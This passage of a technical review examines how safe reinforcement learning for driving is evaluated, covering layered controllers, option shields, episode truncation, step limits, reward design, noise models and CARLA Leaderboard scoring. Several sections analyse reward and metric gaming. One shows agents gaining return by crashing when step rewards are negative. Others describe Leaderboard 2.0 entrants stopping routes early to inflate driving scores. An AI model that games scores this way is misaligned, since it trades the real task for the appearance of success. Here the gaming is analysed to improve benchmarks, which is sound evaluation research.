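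The layered controller trained in two stages. First, the high-level policy learned to choose target lanes and speeds while a programmed controller did the driving. Then a low-level policy learned to do the driving. After training, each complete controller drove 300 test episodes of 25 steps.

| | Single-level | Layered |
|---|---|---|
| Got past the slow cars | 0% | 97.67% |
| Accident rate | 0% | 2.33% |
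| Average return | 3.32 | 13.20 |
| Average speed | 10.29 m/s | 13.42 m/s |
| Average distance | 257 m | 332 m |

The single-level controller never had an accident because it stayed behind the slow car in every drive. The layered controller passed it in 293 of the 300 drives and had seven accidents, so every drive probably ended in either a pass or an accident. Zhang, Yurtsever and Redmill also count stopping on the highway and leaving the road as accidents, so there may have been fewer than seven collisions.

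Seven accidents in about 100 km is a very high rate, but it barely affects the return. At 10 points per accident, the penalties reduced the layered controller's return by an average of 0.23 points per drive, while its higher speed added about 10 points. The layered controller ranks higher by return only because the accident penalty is so small. The penalty would have to be about 430 points for the single-level controller to rank higher.

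Layering alone may not explain the success in overtaking. Both learners used a discount factor of 0.8, so a reward 15 steps away keeps only 3.5% of its value, and a learner that decides at every step has little reason to brake now and overtake later. During its training, the high-level policy could set a new goal only after reaching the previous one, and the published formula discounts once per update. If reaching a goal took five steps and the discount applied once per goal, the same reward would keep 51% of its value. Zhang, Yurtsever and Redmill gave the single-level learner more random exploration, without success, but they report no test with a higher discount factor, which would show whether the controller needed the second layer.

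Jin and colleagues also found that a single-level controller crashed least and drove slowest. They trained each method with five seeds in highway-env, then tested it in dense traffic. They trained their layered controller with and without a safety mechanism that estimates the risk of the planned path from the positions of nearby cars, replaces risky choices at either layer, and can end an option early.

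| Controller | Speed | Lane changes per episode | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-level (PPO) | 8.87 m/s | 1.11 | 0.01% |
| Layered, no safety mechanism | 12.68 m/s | 8.19 | 0.07% |
| Layered, with safety mechanism | 12.61 m/s | 8.03 | 0.03% |

The safety mechanism more than halved the collision rate with almost no loss of speed. This improvement therefore comes from built-in knowledge about risk. The layered structure on its own was associated with faster driving, more lane changes and more collisions. If the collision rate is per unit of time, the layered controller with the safety mechanism had three times as many collisions as PPO by that measure, but about twice as many per kilometre. In tests with recorded highway traffic, the two had the same collision rate (0.02%), although the layered controller drove at 16.09 m/s and PPO at 10.22 m/s.

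Other layered controllers in the same comparison did far worse, so having two layers is evidently a poor predictor of how often a car will crash. One that combines a learned high-level policy with a programmed low-level controller had a collision rate of 0.33% in highway-env, the highest in the comparison.

### Shielding whole options

A shield that checks one step at a time can approve every step of a manoeuvre that is dangerous as a whole. If each of 20 steps is safe with probability 0.98, all 20 are safe only about two times in three. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, shield complete options instead. They define the safety of an option as

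P(safe | s, o) = E[p₁ × p₂ × … × p_d],

where pₖ is the probability that step k is safe according to hand-written rules. The expectation covers the different ways the option can play out from state s.

Calculating this directly would require a model of how the environment behaves, so a neural network learns to estimate it. After each step, the estimate moves towards the safety of that step multiplied by the estimated safety of the rest of the option, or by 1 if the option has ended. The shield then multiplies the policy's probability of choosing each option by the option's estimated safety and rescales the results to add up to 1. This makes dangerous options rarer but doesn't forbid them. For example, if the policy gives two options a 50% chance each and their safety is 0.9 and 0.3, the shield changes their probabilities to 75% and 25%.

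Ascari and colleagues tested this in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid, where the car can move one cell in any of four directions or stop. Each of the four options drives the car to the next intersection in one direction. In half the episodes it is "school time" and pedestrians stand on the shortest route. The larger map also has a military zone that the car must never enter. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, and an episode ends at the goal, at a safety violation or after a fixed number of steps. A drive that reaches the goal in L steps has a return of γᴸ⁻¹, so the discount correctly depends on the number of steps, not the number of options. They trained each method for 500,000 steps with ten seeds.

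On the large map, only two of the rival methods consistently learned to reach the goal. Both use options, one with no safety mechanism and one with the Lagrangian method. The shielded learner also reached the goal, with 87% fewer violations during training than the unprotected learner and 83% fewer than the Lagrangian one. These figures are for a shield that learns its safety estimates during the same training. When the estimates came from an earlier training phase, violations were close to zero, but the paper doesn't say whether that total includes violations from the earlier phase.

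The methods that never reached the goal also had few violations, and Ascari and colleagues rightly leave them out of this comparison. Violation counts alone may not separate them from methods that do reach it. In the paper's tuning runs, a learner with options and a penalty for violations had about 140 violations and a return of 0, while the chosen Lagrangian setting had 773 violations and a return of 0.60, which corresponds to about 100 steps per drive if every drive succeeds. An 83% reduction from 773 would leave the shielded learner with about 130 violations, nearly the same as the learner that never reached the goal.

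The fixed number of training steps exaggerates the difference in total violations between learners that arrive and learners that don't. In 500,000 steps, a learner that takes 100 steps per drive completes 5,000 drives, while one that always wanders until the 800-step limit completes only 625. Since a violation ends the drive, the successful learner has many more chances to commit one. It would be useful to report violations per drive alongside the totals.

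On the large map, the options solved the navigation problem and the shield provided most of the safety. No learner without options reached the goal, with or without a shield. The learner with options but no shield reached it, but had nearly eight times as many violations as the learner with both. The options also contain built-in knowledge, because they already encode how to follow a road to the next intersection.

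On a smaller map, where the car sometimes repeats its previous move instead of making the chosen one, a learner with a one-step shield and no options also solved the task. The two shields can be compared more closely here because they use the same safety rules. The option shield had 75% fewer violations than the one-step shield when it learned its estimates during training, and 98% fewer when it used estimates learned beforehand. Looking further ahead helps because a car that starts braking next to a pedestrian may not stop in time.

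Even this comparison changes two things, because the learner gains both options and a shield that looks beyond the next step. A version with options and the old one-step shield would show how much each contributes. All the shielded learners also have correct rules and sensors that always report exactly which neighbouring cells are dangerous. The 75% reduction therefore applies to a car that can already identify dangerous neighbouring cells and only has to learn which routes lead to them.

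## When an episode ends: crashes, step limits and truncation

A simulated drive can end when the car crashes or arrives, or when the simulator reaches a step limit. The rule for ending episodes determines how much driving each one contains, how many crashes it can include and how much reward the car can earn. It also affects what the car learns, because the learning algorithm rates each situation by the expected future reward.

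### Termination and truncation

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) presents a standard software interface between learning programs and simulators that signals termination and truncation separately. An episode terminates when the car reaches a state that ends the drive, such as a crash or arrival at its destination. It is truncated if time runs out while the drive could still have continued. OpenAI Gym, the older interface on which Gymnasium builds, did not clearly separate the two.

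In highway-env, a crash is a termination, and the 40-second limit is a truncation unless the task really is to drive for 40 seconds.

The distinction matters because most learners estimate the value of each state, meaning the expected discounted reward from that state onwards. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how a time limit should enter this estimate. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the learner moves its estimate for s towards a target y:

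y = r after a termination,

y = r + γv(s′) after any other step, including a truncation,

where v(s′) is its current estimate for s′. A crashed car earns nothing more, so the future counts as zero. After a truncation, the car would have gone on earning, so the learner has to fill in the unseen part with its own estimate.

Suppose a car earns 1 point per step and never crashes. With γ = 0.99, the value of driving on is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. If the learner treats the step limit as a real ending, the target for the last step is 1, although the target for the same situation in the middle of an episode is 100. The learner's input doesn't include the time step, so its estimate averages the two. With a limit of 100 steps, one step in 100 is treated as an ending, and the estimate settles near 50 (the solution of v = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × v). With a limit of 1,000 steps, it settles near 91.

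This error makes the learner underestimate the harm of a crash. Part of that harm is the reward the car can no longer earn, and a learner that estimates future reward at 50 instead of 100 counts only half of this lost reward. The opposite programming error, treating a crash as a truncation, leaves out the lost reward completely, because the learner then estimates future reward as if the wrecked car could drive on.

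Pardo and colleagues tested their rule on simulated robots, with ten seeds per task. They trained a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker in episodes of at most 300 steps and tested them for up to a million steps. Learners that used the rule did much better than standard PPO. In another run, the hopper trained in episodes of only 200 steps and learned to keep going for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

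*Learning to Locomote* (2020) confirms the benefit on similar robots with a limit of 1,000 steps. The improvement was largest for robots that reach the limit more readily. Likewise, the error should do the most damage once a car drives well, because a learner that has stopped crashing reaches the step limit in almost every episode, whereas it rarely did so when it was crashing after 50 steps.

### When the deadline is real

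Some tasks stop at a fixed time, and nothing after it matters. In such tasks, Pardo and colleagues treat the time limit as a real ending and include the remaining time in the learner's input. Their simulated hopper then learned to throw itself forwards just before the limit to gain distance. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race that ends after a fixed number of laps. If the finish is treated as a termination, the car can cross the line at a speed that would make it crash in the next bend, and lose nothing by it. Treating the finish as a truncation gives the car a reason to drive as though the race continued.

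Pardo and colleagues also built a small driving task in which time pressure creates danger. A car sits in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. At each step it can wait, which has a 50% chance of moving it forward one place, or overtake, which has an 80% chance of moving it forward but a 10% chance of causing a collision. The only reward is 1 point for reaching the exit.

With unlimited time, a car that always waits is certain to arrive, while one that always overtakes arrives in only 35% of drives ((8/9)⁹) and crashes in the rest. With nine steps left, the car must advance on every step to arrive, so its chance of arriving is 0.2% (0.5⁹) if it always waits and 13% (0.8⁹) if it always overtakes. The learner whose input included the remaining time adapted its choices to it, while the learner without that input settled on worse strategies that varied with the seed.

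A crash rate measured under such a deadline therefore applies only to driving under the same deadline. Most step limits in driving research don't correspond to anything on the road, since a real car has to keep driving safely after step 1,000. These limits should therefore count as truncations.

### How the step limit changes the crash rate

Suppose a car crashes with the same probability p in every step, and an episode ends at the first crash or after H steps. The car survives the whole episode with probability (1 − p)^H, so the share of episodes with a crash is

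q = 1 − (1 − p)^H.

The car drives its first step for certain, its second with probability 1 − p, its third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. The mean length of an episode is therefore

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(H−1) = q/p.

The table applies these formulas to a careful controller and to one that is four times as likely to crash in any given step.

| | Careful (p = 0.001) | Reckless (p = 0.004) |
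|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a crash, H = 100 | 9.5% | 33.0% |
| Mean length, H = 100 | 95 steps | 83 steps |
| Episodes with a crash, H = 1,000 | 63.2% | 98.2% |
| Mean length, H = 1,000 | 632 steps | 245 steps |
| Crashes per 1,000 steps, either limit | 1 | 4 |

With the short limit, the reckless controller crashes in 3.5 times as many episodes as the careful one. With the long limit, the ratio is only 1.6, because almost all of the reckless controller's episodes end in a crash and the percentage can hardly rise further. If one paper tests the reckless controller with a limit of 100 steps and another tests the careful one with a limit of 1,000, the reckless controller appears to be about twice as safe (33.0% against 63.2%). Dividing all crashes by all steps avoids this problem, since q divided by q/p is p whatever the limit.

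The length of a test can strongly affect its results. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) tested TransFuser++, a network that learned to drive in CARLA by imitating a programmed expert. On 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous situation, it completed 67% without an infraction and scored 84 out of 100 on CARLA's main measure. On the official validation routes, which average 12.4 km and contain around 100 such situations, it scored about 1. If it had an independent 67% chance of handling each situation without an infraction, its chance of completing a long route without one would be 0.67¹⁰⁰, or practically zero.

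A constant p is a simplification. If the first junction is 150 steps from the start, an episode limited to 100 steps never reaches it, and dividing by the number of steps can't correct for that.

In a simulator that replays recorded traffic, vehicles can appear or vanish partway through a drive because the recording car had not yet detected them or stopped detecting them. The risk then changes for reasons unrelated to the learner. *TrafficGen* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a large collection of recordings from the driverless-car company Waymo, only 30% of the vehicle tracks last longer than 10 seconds and only 12% cover the whole scene. The end of the recording is also a truncation, so Pardo and colleagues' rule applies to it as it does to a step limit.

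Experimenters can check for changing risk by splitting episodes into blocks of, say, 100 steps and reporting what share of the cars still driving at the start of each block crash within it. Equal shares mean p is roughly constant. If the shares rise or fall, results from short episodes are a poor guide to long drives.

### Training budgets in episodes and in steps

Experimenters also have to decide how long each learner trains. Some fix the number of episodes and others the number of steps. The two budgets give different crash counts for the same pair of drivers, here with H = 1,000 and with p held constant to keep the arithmetic simple:

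| | Careful (p = 0.001) | Reckless (p = 0.004) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 1,000 episodes: crashes | 632 | 982 |
| Budget of 1,000 episodes: steps driven | 632,000 | 245,000 |
| Budget of 500,000 steps: crashes | 500 | 2,000 |
| Budget of 500,000 steps: episodes started | 791 | 2,037 |

When drivers train for the same number of episodes, the reckless driver crashes about 1.6 times as often but gets less than half as much practice. If it learns more slowly, the lack of practice may be the reason. Comparing the drivers after the same number of steps would test this.

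With a budget in steps, both drivers get the same amount of practice, and their crash counts show the full fourfold difference. But the careful driver starts fewer than half as many episodes as the other driver, so if each episode begins on a new road, it sees fewer roads and may do worse on unfamiliar ones. Either budget is acceptable, but a paper should report episodes, steps and crashes so that readers can convert between them.

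### What a crash costs when it ends the drive

With a limit of 1,000 steps and episodes that end at the first crash, the careful and reckless controllers average 0.63 and 0.98 crashes per episode. If each car could drive on after a crash with the same risk as before, they would average 1 and 4. Ending the episode at the first crash is closer to what happens after a serious crash on the road, but it hides most of the difference between the two controllers when the step limit is long.

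When a crash ends the drive, the car also loses the reward it would have earned later, which is often far more than the explicit crash penalty. Suppose a car earns 1 point per step, with a limit of 1,000 steps and a crash penalty of 50. If it crashes after 200 steps, its return is 150 instead of 1,000. Of the 850 points it loses, 800 come from the early ending, so doubling the penalty would only raise the loss to 900.

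The effect reverses if the step rewards are negative. An experimenter who wants the car to hurry might charge it 1 point per step until it arrives. Suppose the car is 100 steps from its destination and the crash penalty is 20. Driving on costs 100 points and crashing at once costs about 20, so the car earns a higher return by hitting the nearest wall. In general, a crash is the cheaper choice when

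P < c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ),

where P is the crash penalty, c the charge per step and n the number of steps still to drive. With γ = 0.99, c = 1 and n = 100, the right-hand side is 63. For a car that can't yet find its destination, n has no upper limit and the right-hand side approaches 100, so only a penalty above 100 guarantees that crashing never pays.

Such a car would appear to improve on a reward curve, from −100 to −20 per episode, while its crash rate rose towards 100%. The same calculation applies to any other way the car can end an episode, such as leaving the road.

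Making all step rewards positive removes the incentive to crash but can encourage the car to delay arriving. If each step earns 0.5 points, driving forever gives a discounted return of 50 points at γ = 0.99. If arriving earns 10 points and ends the episode, the car does better by never arriving. The arrival bonus has to exceed the discounted return from continuing to drive.

### A lane-changing experiment from 2019

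Early endings are central to the results of Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) in *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated a 400-metre, two-lane road in CARLA with the learner's car and two others. One of the other cars is slow, and the faster one behind it may pull out in front of the learner. The learner chooses when to change speed or lane, and a programmed controller carries out the choice.

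Only one of the learner's two versions has a supervisor, which predicts whether the other driver will change lanes. The supervisor projects the cars' positions 0.7 seconds ahead and replaces any choice that would bring them too close together. Both versions trained for 1,500 epochs, where an epoch is one drive that ends at a collision or at the end of the road.

The unsupervised learner had 129 collisions, reported as 8.6% of its epochs, and the supervised learner had none. The paper's figures are inconsistent. The 129 collisions would be 8.6% of 1,500 epochs, but the paper lists 1,200 epochs among its settings. Elsewhere it gives the unsupervised collision rate as about 14.5% of training epochs and 3.46% of trials after learning had settled.

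In the first 200 epochs, the supervised learner also collected much more reward. The two curves met at around epoch 800. Chen and colleagues explain that the supervised learner had more driving to learn from early on because collisions didn't cut its epochs short.

That explanation is plausible because the training budget was fixed in epochs, but the lost driving can't have been large overall. If complete epochs are about equally long, collisions in 8.6% of all epochs remove at most 8.6% of the driving. The loss could have mattered early in training if most collisions happened then. In the extreme case where all 129 collisions happened in the first 200 epochs, about two-thirds of those epochs would have ended early.

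The reward formula is a more direct cause of the gap. A collision subtracts 2,000 points, while an ordinary step earns at most 10. At the target speed of 12.5 m/s, the car needs 32 seconds to drive the whole road. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, a perfect drive earns 3,200 points, and a car that crashes halfway loses 2,000 points as a penalty and misses another 1,600 it could have earned. The curve without a safeguard would be lower even if both learners had learned the same amount, as with Alshiekh and colleagues' shield.

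The program also stored each of the supervised learner's blocked choices as if it had ended in a collision, with the penalty and no following state. This extra information may have sped up its learning as much as the longer epochs did.

An agent could not have improved its return in this task by crashing to escape further penalties. The largest penalty for a step without a crash is 18 points, 15 for following too closely and 3 for straying from the lane centre. Even an endless series of such steps has a discounted return of −1,800 at the paper's γ of 0.99, which is better than the −2,000 for a crash.

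Chen and colleagues conclude that their method guarantees safety during training. However, the other cars followed the same lane-changing model that the supervisor used to predict them. That model had matched 83% of the decisions of the one volunteer whose driving supplied the data, so the supervisor would sometimes mispredict real drivers.

### Ending a drive to protect the score

In CARLA's public competition, the Leaderboard, a collision does not end the drive. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, a route ends early if, among other things, the car strays more than 30 metres from it, takes no action for 180 simulated seconds or takes too long to finish. The 180-second rule is presumably meant to remove stuck cars, but it also lets a car end its own drive by standing still.

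Under version 2.0, standing still could be the best strategy, because every infraction multiplies the driving score by a penalty factor. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign.

Zimmerlin and colleagues worked out where the car should stop. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, x the completed share and I the average factor by which infractions multiply the score in each kilometre. Infractions over a distance of Lx then give a factor of I^(Lx), and the score is about

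S(x) = 100 · x · I^(Lx).

Its logarithm is ln 100 + ln x + Lx ln I. The slope of that is 1/x + L ln I, which is zero at

x = −1/(L ln I).

Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I = 0.43 for their own car. With L = 10.3 km, the best share of the route to complete is 0.115, so the car should stop after about 1.2 km. This distance, Lx = −1/ln I, doesn't depend on the length of the route.

Finishing a 10.3 km route is the better choice only if I is above 0.907. If the car's only infractions are collisions with vehicles, that means fewer than about two collisions on the whole route.

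Zimmerlin and colleagues then tested the idea on the official validation routes. Both columns are for the same trained network and differ only in whether the car stops after about a kilometre.

| | Drives on | Stops early |
|---|---|---|
| Route completed | 68.53% | 11.47% |
| Infraction factor | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Driving score | 0.96 | 5.10 |

The score rose more than fivefold although the driving had not improved. The score of a version that had never trained in the test town rose in the same way, from 1.08 to 3.73.

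The formula predicts a score of about 4.2 at the best stopping point, fairly close to the measured 5.10. For a car that completes 69% of the route, it predicts less than 0.2, well below the measured 0.96. One likely reason is that the formula spreads infractions evenly, while in practice a few routes go much better than the rest and raise the average.

In the 2024 competition, the car stopped after 1.5 km, a little later than the calculation recommended, because I and L were only estimates. It came second in the track for cars without a detailed map. Zimmerlin and colleagues note that none of the good entries completed more than 18.1% of the distance, and infer that all of them stopped early, on purpose or in effect. Low completion alone is weak evidence of intent, since a car that gets stuck also completes little. But the organisers at CARLA have since confirmed that participants had worked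 out that ending the simulation partway gave higher scores than trying to finish.

### The reformed driving score

CARLA changed the formula in March 2025. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new infraction factor as

P = 1/(1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ),

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is a coefficient: 1.0 for pedestrians, 0.7 for vehicles, 0.6 for fixed objects, 0.4 for red lights and 0.25 for stop signs. If the weighted infractions add up to k per kilometre, the score after a share x of the route is

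S(x) = 100x/(1 + kLx), with slope 100/(1 + kLx)².

The slope is always positive, so a car with a steady infraction rate gains by driving on, however high that rate is. The table shows this for a car that hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route. The last column shows an alternative that Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed, which bases the infraction factor on infractions per kilometre instead of the total.

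| Distance before stopping | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Infractions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 6.0 | 5.9 | 6 |
| 2 km | 7.2 | 8.3 | 12 |
| 5 km | 3.9 | 11.1 | 30 |
| 10 km | 0.6 | 12.5 | 60 |

CARLA describes the new penalty as linear, but the score is not linear, only the sum in its denominator. The second half of the route adds only 1.4 points in version 2.1, compared with 30 in the last column.

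Version 2.1 also leaves an incentive to stop when the danger lies late in the route. Suppose a car can complete the first half of a 10 km route without an infraction but would hit two vehicles in the second half. Stopping at the halfway point gives 50 points, while finishing gives 100/(1 + 1.4) = 41.7. If the score used infractions per kilometre, finishing would give 100 × 0.6^0.2 = 90. CARLA's statement that early stopping will no longer work therefore holds for steady infraction rates, but not for a car that can detect a difficult stretch ahead.

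The per-kilometre score reversed the ranking in Zimmerlin and colleagues' test. They made each penalty five times harsher to keep the scores in a familiar range. *PlanT 2.0* reports that TransFuser++ then scored 4.94 when it kept driving. The version that stopped early scored much lower.

CARLA advises against comparing scores from the two versions of the Leaderboard. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* uses the 2.1 formula without early stopping, and its results show why scores still need to be reported with the distance driven. The study added a collision-warning signal to TransFuser++ and tested the modified model three times on the 20 validation routes.

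| | Original | With warning signal |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 97.9 km | 104.3 km |
| Collisions per kilometre | 1.647 | 1.609 |
| Collisions in total (distance × rate) | 161 | 168 |
| Infraction factor | 0.182 | 0.217 |
| Driving score | 4.44 | 5.07 |

The car with the warning signal had more collisions in total than the original, because it got stuck less often and drove further. It therefore ranks below the original on total collisions, but above it on collisions per kilometre and driving score. Its infraction factor was 19% higher, far more than a 2% lower collision rate can explain. The rest may come from other infractions, from a shift towards less heavily penalised collisions, or from the way collisions were spread over the routes. Publishing each route's distance, infractions and reason for ending would show which.

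## Random error terms in sensing, control, traffic and starting positions

A simulated car can have perfect sensors, brakes that respond exactly as commanded and nearby cars that always behave predictably. To make the driving more realistic, many experimenters add random disturbances, called error terms. The size and type of these errors affect the crash rate and can change which controller looks safer.

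### Where errors enter the simulation

| Error in | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | oₜ = h(sₜ) + εₜ | A distance reading is 0.3 m too long |
| Control | ãₜ = aₜ + ηₜ | The car brakes at 4.6 m/s² instead of 5 |
| Traffic | bₜ = g(sₜ) + ζₜ | The car ahead suddenly slows by 5 m/s |
| Dynamics | sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, ãₜ, bₜ) + wₜ | A gust pushes the car sideways |
| Starting position | s₀ = s̄ + δ | The drive begins 0.4 m left of the lane centre |

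Here sₜ is the state at step t, and h(sₜ) is what perfect sensors would report. The policy requests the action aₜ, but the car carries out ãₜ. The other cars' normal behavior is g(sₜ), and their actual behavior is bₜ. The function f is the simulator's physics, and s̄ is the intended starting state. The last symbol in each formula is the random error.

Some errors can't be written as these sums. With a delay of k steps, the car carries out aₜ₋ₖ, the action the policy requested k steps earlier. If the brakes respond 0.2 seconds late at 30 m/s, the car travels 6 metres before it begins to slow. On the smaller of Ascari and colleagues' two maps, the car has to repeat its previous move with probability 0.3. Errors have a frequency as well as a size. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) disturbs a simulated robot's actions with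 errors whose standard deviation is half the action range, and varies how often they occur.

Exploration noise is a random term ξₜ that the learner adds on purpose, so that it may request π(oₜ) + ξₜ instead of its policy's action π(oₜ). The learner records the action with this noise included. A control error changes the action after the learner has requested it, so the recorded action can differ from what the car did. Control errors, unlike exploration noise, normally stay on during evaluation. "Action noise of 0.1" could refer to either, so a paper that reports it has to specify which.

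### Random traffic in SafeDQN

Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022), in *How to Learn from Risk*, trained a learner called SafeDQN that estimates future reward and crash risk separately. They tested it in SUMO on two turns, a roundabout and three highway tasks, and randomised the traffic in four ways:

- Vehicles appear at each entry point with a probability drawn from between 0.2 and 0.6.
- Each vehicle's preferred speed is the speed limit times a random factor. The factor comes from a normal distribution with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 1, and values outside the range from 0.4 to 2 move to the nearer end of it.
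- Every 3 seconds, a random vehicle in a 60-degree cone ahead of the learner's car makes an emergency stop.
- At every step, a random vehicle in the cone changes its desired speed for 3 seconds. The change is 5 m/s times a draw from a standard normal distribution.

The speed factor is clipped to between 0.4 and 2, which makes the vehicles' preferred speeds far from normally distributed. About 38% of the draws fall below 0.4 and about 10% above 2, so nearly half the vehicles prefer either 20 or 100 km/h on a street with a 50 km/h limit. The random speed changes are not limited. About a third of them are larger than 5 m/s, and one in 22 is larger than 10 m/s.

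Schmidt and colleagues say that the random braking and speed changes noticeably improved safety in initial experiments, but they give no figures. SafeDQN's reported crash rate, which comes from selected checkpoints, was 0% in five of the six tasks. All four kinds of randomness concern the traffic rather than the sensors. Schmidt and colleagues also found that the learner's estimates of risk and reward were relatively sensitive to small variations in its observations. Some sensitivity is reasonable, because a small difference in position can decide whether two paths cross, but it could also cause bad decisions when the readings are wrong. The low crash rates are therefore weak evidence that SafeDQN would be safe in a car with imperfect sensors.

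### Two controllers that stop short of an obstacle

Suppose one controller aims to stop 1 metre short of an obstacle and another aims to stop 2 metres short. The car's estimate of its position has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A controller that aims to stop d metres short crashes if the error carries it more than d metres too far, which happens with probability

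P(crash) = 1 − Φ(d/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Standard deviation σ | Crashes, aiming 1 m short | Crashes, aiming 2 m short | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | – |
| 0.5 m | 2.3% | 0.003% | 2.3 | about 700 |
| 1 m | 15.9% | 2.3% | 13.6 | 7.0 |
| 2 m | 30.9% | 15.9% | 15.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 m | 42.1% | 34.5% | 7.6 | 1.2 |

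Without random errors, the crash count can't distinguish the controllers. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, one looks about 700 times as safe as the other, and with 2 metres only about twice as safe. The difference in percentage points grows with the noise to a peak of about 16 near σ = 1.5 m, then shrinks. The controllers are the same in every row, so the noise level determines whether they appear to differ and by how much. A claim that one controller "halves the crash rate" is therefore meaningful only for the noise level of the test.

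The noise level also affects how many tests are necessary. At 0.5 metres, even the controller that aims 1 metre short has a 10% chance of completing 100 stops without a crash. The more cautious controller would crash about once in 32,000 stops on average. Importance sampling reduces the number of stops needed by drawing dangerous errors more often and giving each of them less weight. The experimenter could draw errors with a mean of 2 metres instead of 0, so that the cautious controller crashes in half of its stops. Each crash with an error of ε metres then counts as e^(8−8ε) crashes, which is about 0.0003 for an error of exactly 2 metres. Dividing the weighted total by the number of stops gives an estimate of the true crash rate.

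*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses importance sampling to find sensor errors that lead to collisions. When another car cut in, errors along the direction of travel mattered more than sideways errors. According to the paper, the accuracy of its sensor noise model limits how far such findings generalize.

How long errors last can reverse the ranking of two controllers. Suppose the controller that aims 1 metre short averages 25 position readings, corrected for the car's own movement, while the other uses only one. If σ = 2 m and every reading has a fresh error, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the first controller's error to 2/√25 = 0.4 m. It then crashes in 0.6% of stops, and the other crashes in 15.9%. But if the error stays the same throughout a stop, as it might with a badly mounted sensor, averaging doesn't help, and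 the first controller crashes in 30.9% of stops while the other still crashes in 15.9%. A paper should therefore report how long errors last as well as how large they are.

### Driving tests at several noise levels

A crash curve shows the crash rate at several noise levels, so readers can look up the level that fits their own sensors. *CoPark* (2026) reports such figures for a parking controller, adding normally distributed errors at three levels to the other cars' positions and headings in the controller's input. Collisions between cars rise from 2.4% without noise to 5.6% at the highest level. Collisions with stationary obstacles stay between 1.7% and 2.2% because the controller follows a path planned from a map, which the noise doesn't affect. A combined collision rate would not show which part of the controller is vulnerable to noise.

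The share of successful parking attempts falls by 9.1 percentage points at the highest noise level, but collisions account for at most about 3.7 points of this. Most of the additional failures must have happened without a collision, so some of the effect of noise appears only in the completion rate.

*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) compares several safe learning methods with and without an added safety prediction. The tests used 500 recorded traffic scenarios with increasing errors in the car's observations. Costs stayed between about 0 and 3 for the methods with the safety prediction but increased for those without it. Comparing the methods at several noise levels is more useful than comparing them at only one, although the cost isn't a crash rate.

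More noise doesn't always produce more violations. In *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026), strong observation noise reduced a racing car's average speed from 43.7 to 41.2 m/s. Two counts of how often the car's motion exceeded safe limits also fell, from 17.4 to 16.7 and from 5.2 to 3.9, possibly because a slower car is less likely to reach those limits.

Errors in starting positions test whether the car can recover from situations it would not normally get into. *V-Max* (2025) disturbed the starts of recorded traffic scenarios and compared a driver trained by reinforcement learning with one trained to imitate people. The imitating driver did much worse than it had from undisturbed starts, because the disturbed ones put it in situations unlike those it had learned from. The reinforcement learner's collision rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%, and its rate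 of leaving the road from 0.74% to 1.7%. *V-Max* describes this loss of performance as small, although the collision rate nearly doubled. In 294 scenarios, the increase was from about five collisions to nine, so chance could explain it.

### Why a safety guarantee can fail

A shield can guarantee safety if every error stays within a known bound. Suppose the braking test of De Cooman and Suykens requires a gap of 50 metres and the distance reading is never off by more than 1.5 metres. Requiring a measured gap of 51.5 metres is then enough. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, give the general rule that the shield allows an action u in state x only if the next state f(x, u, w) is safe for every disturbance w within the bound. For the guarantee to last, at least one such action must always be available.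 The bound also has to be tight, because a shield built for very large errors will block a lot of harmless driving.

A normally distributed error has no bound, so no margin is always sufficient. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, an error exceeds a 2-metre margin about once in 32,000 readings. A car that takes ten independent readings per second takes 36,000 in an hour, so its chance of at least one such error in that time is about 68%. Not every such error causes a crash, but the proof no longer rules one out. An experimenter can restore the guarantee by cutting off all simulated errors above 2 metres, but the result then applies only to real sensors whose errors never exceed that limit.

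A shield can still limit the probability of a violation when errors are unbounded. The shields in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* normally allow an action only if the chance of staying safe for a set number of steps is at least 1 − θ, where θ is the tolerated risk. If random outcomes lead the learner to a state where no action meets this threshold, the shield allows only the safest action and those almost as safe.

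A guarantee can also fail when its model of the car or traffic is even slightly wrong. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built shields that people can read as decision trees and tested them in highway-env. On the highway, the shield had to keep a distance of 20 metres and tolerate no risk. With three lanes and variable speed, the learner still crashed a few times during shielded training, which Rieder and colleagues attribute to an inaccurate model of the simulator.

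Rieder and colleagues don't identify the inaccuracy, but one detail of their model shows how easily one could arise. In highway-env, the car's speed after a lane change or after doing nothing depends partly on its previous action, so they had to add that action to the model. Without it, a shield could predict the wrong speed and approve a manoeuvre that leaves too small a gap, even though the proof would still be correct for the modelled car.

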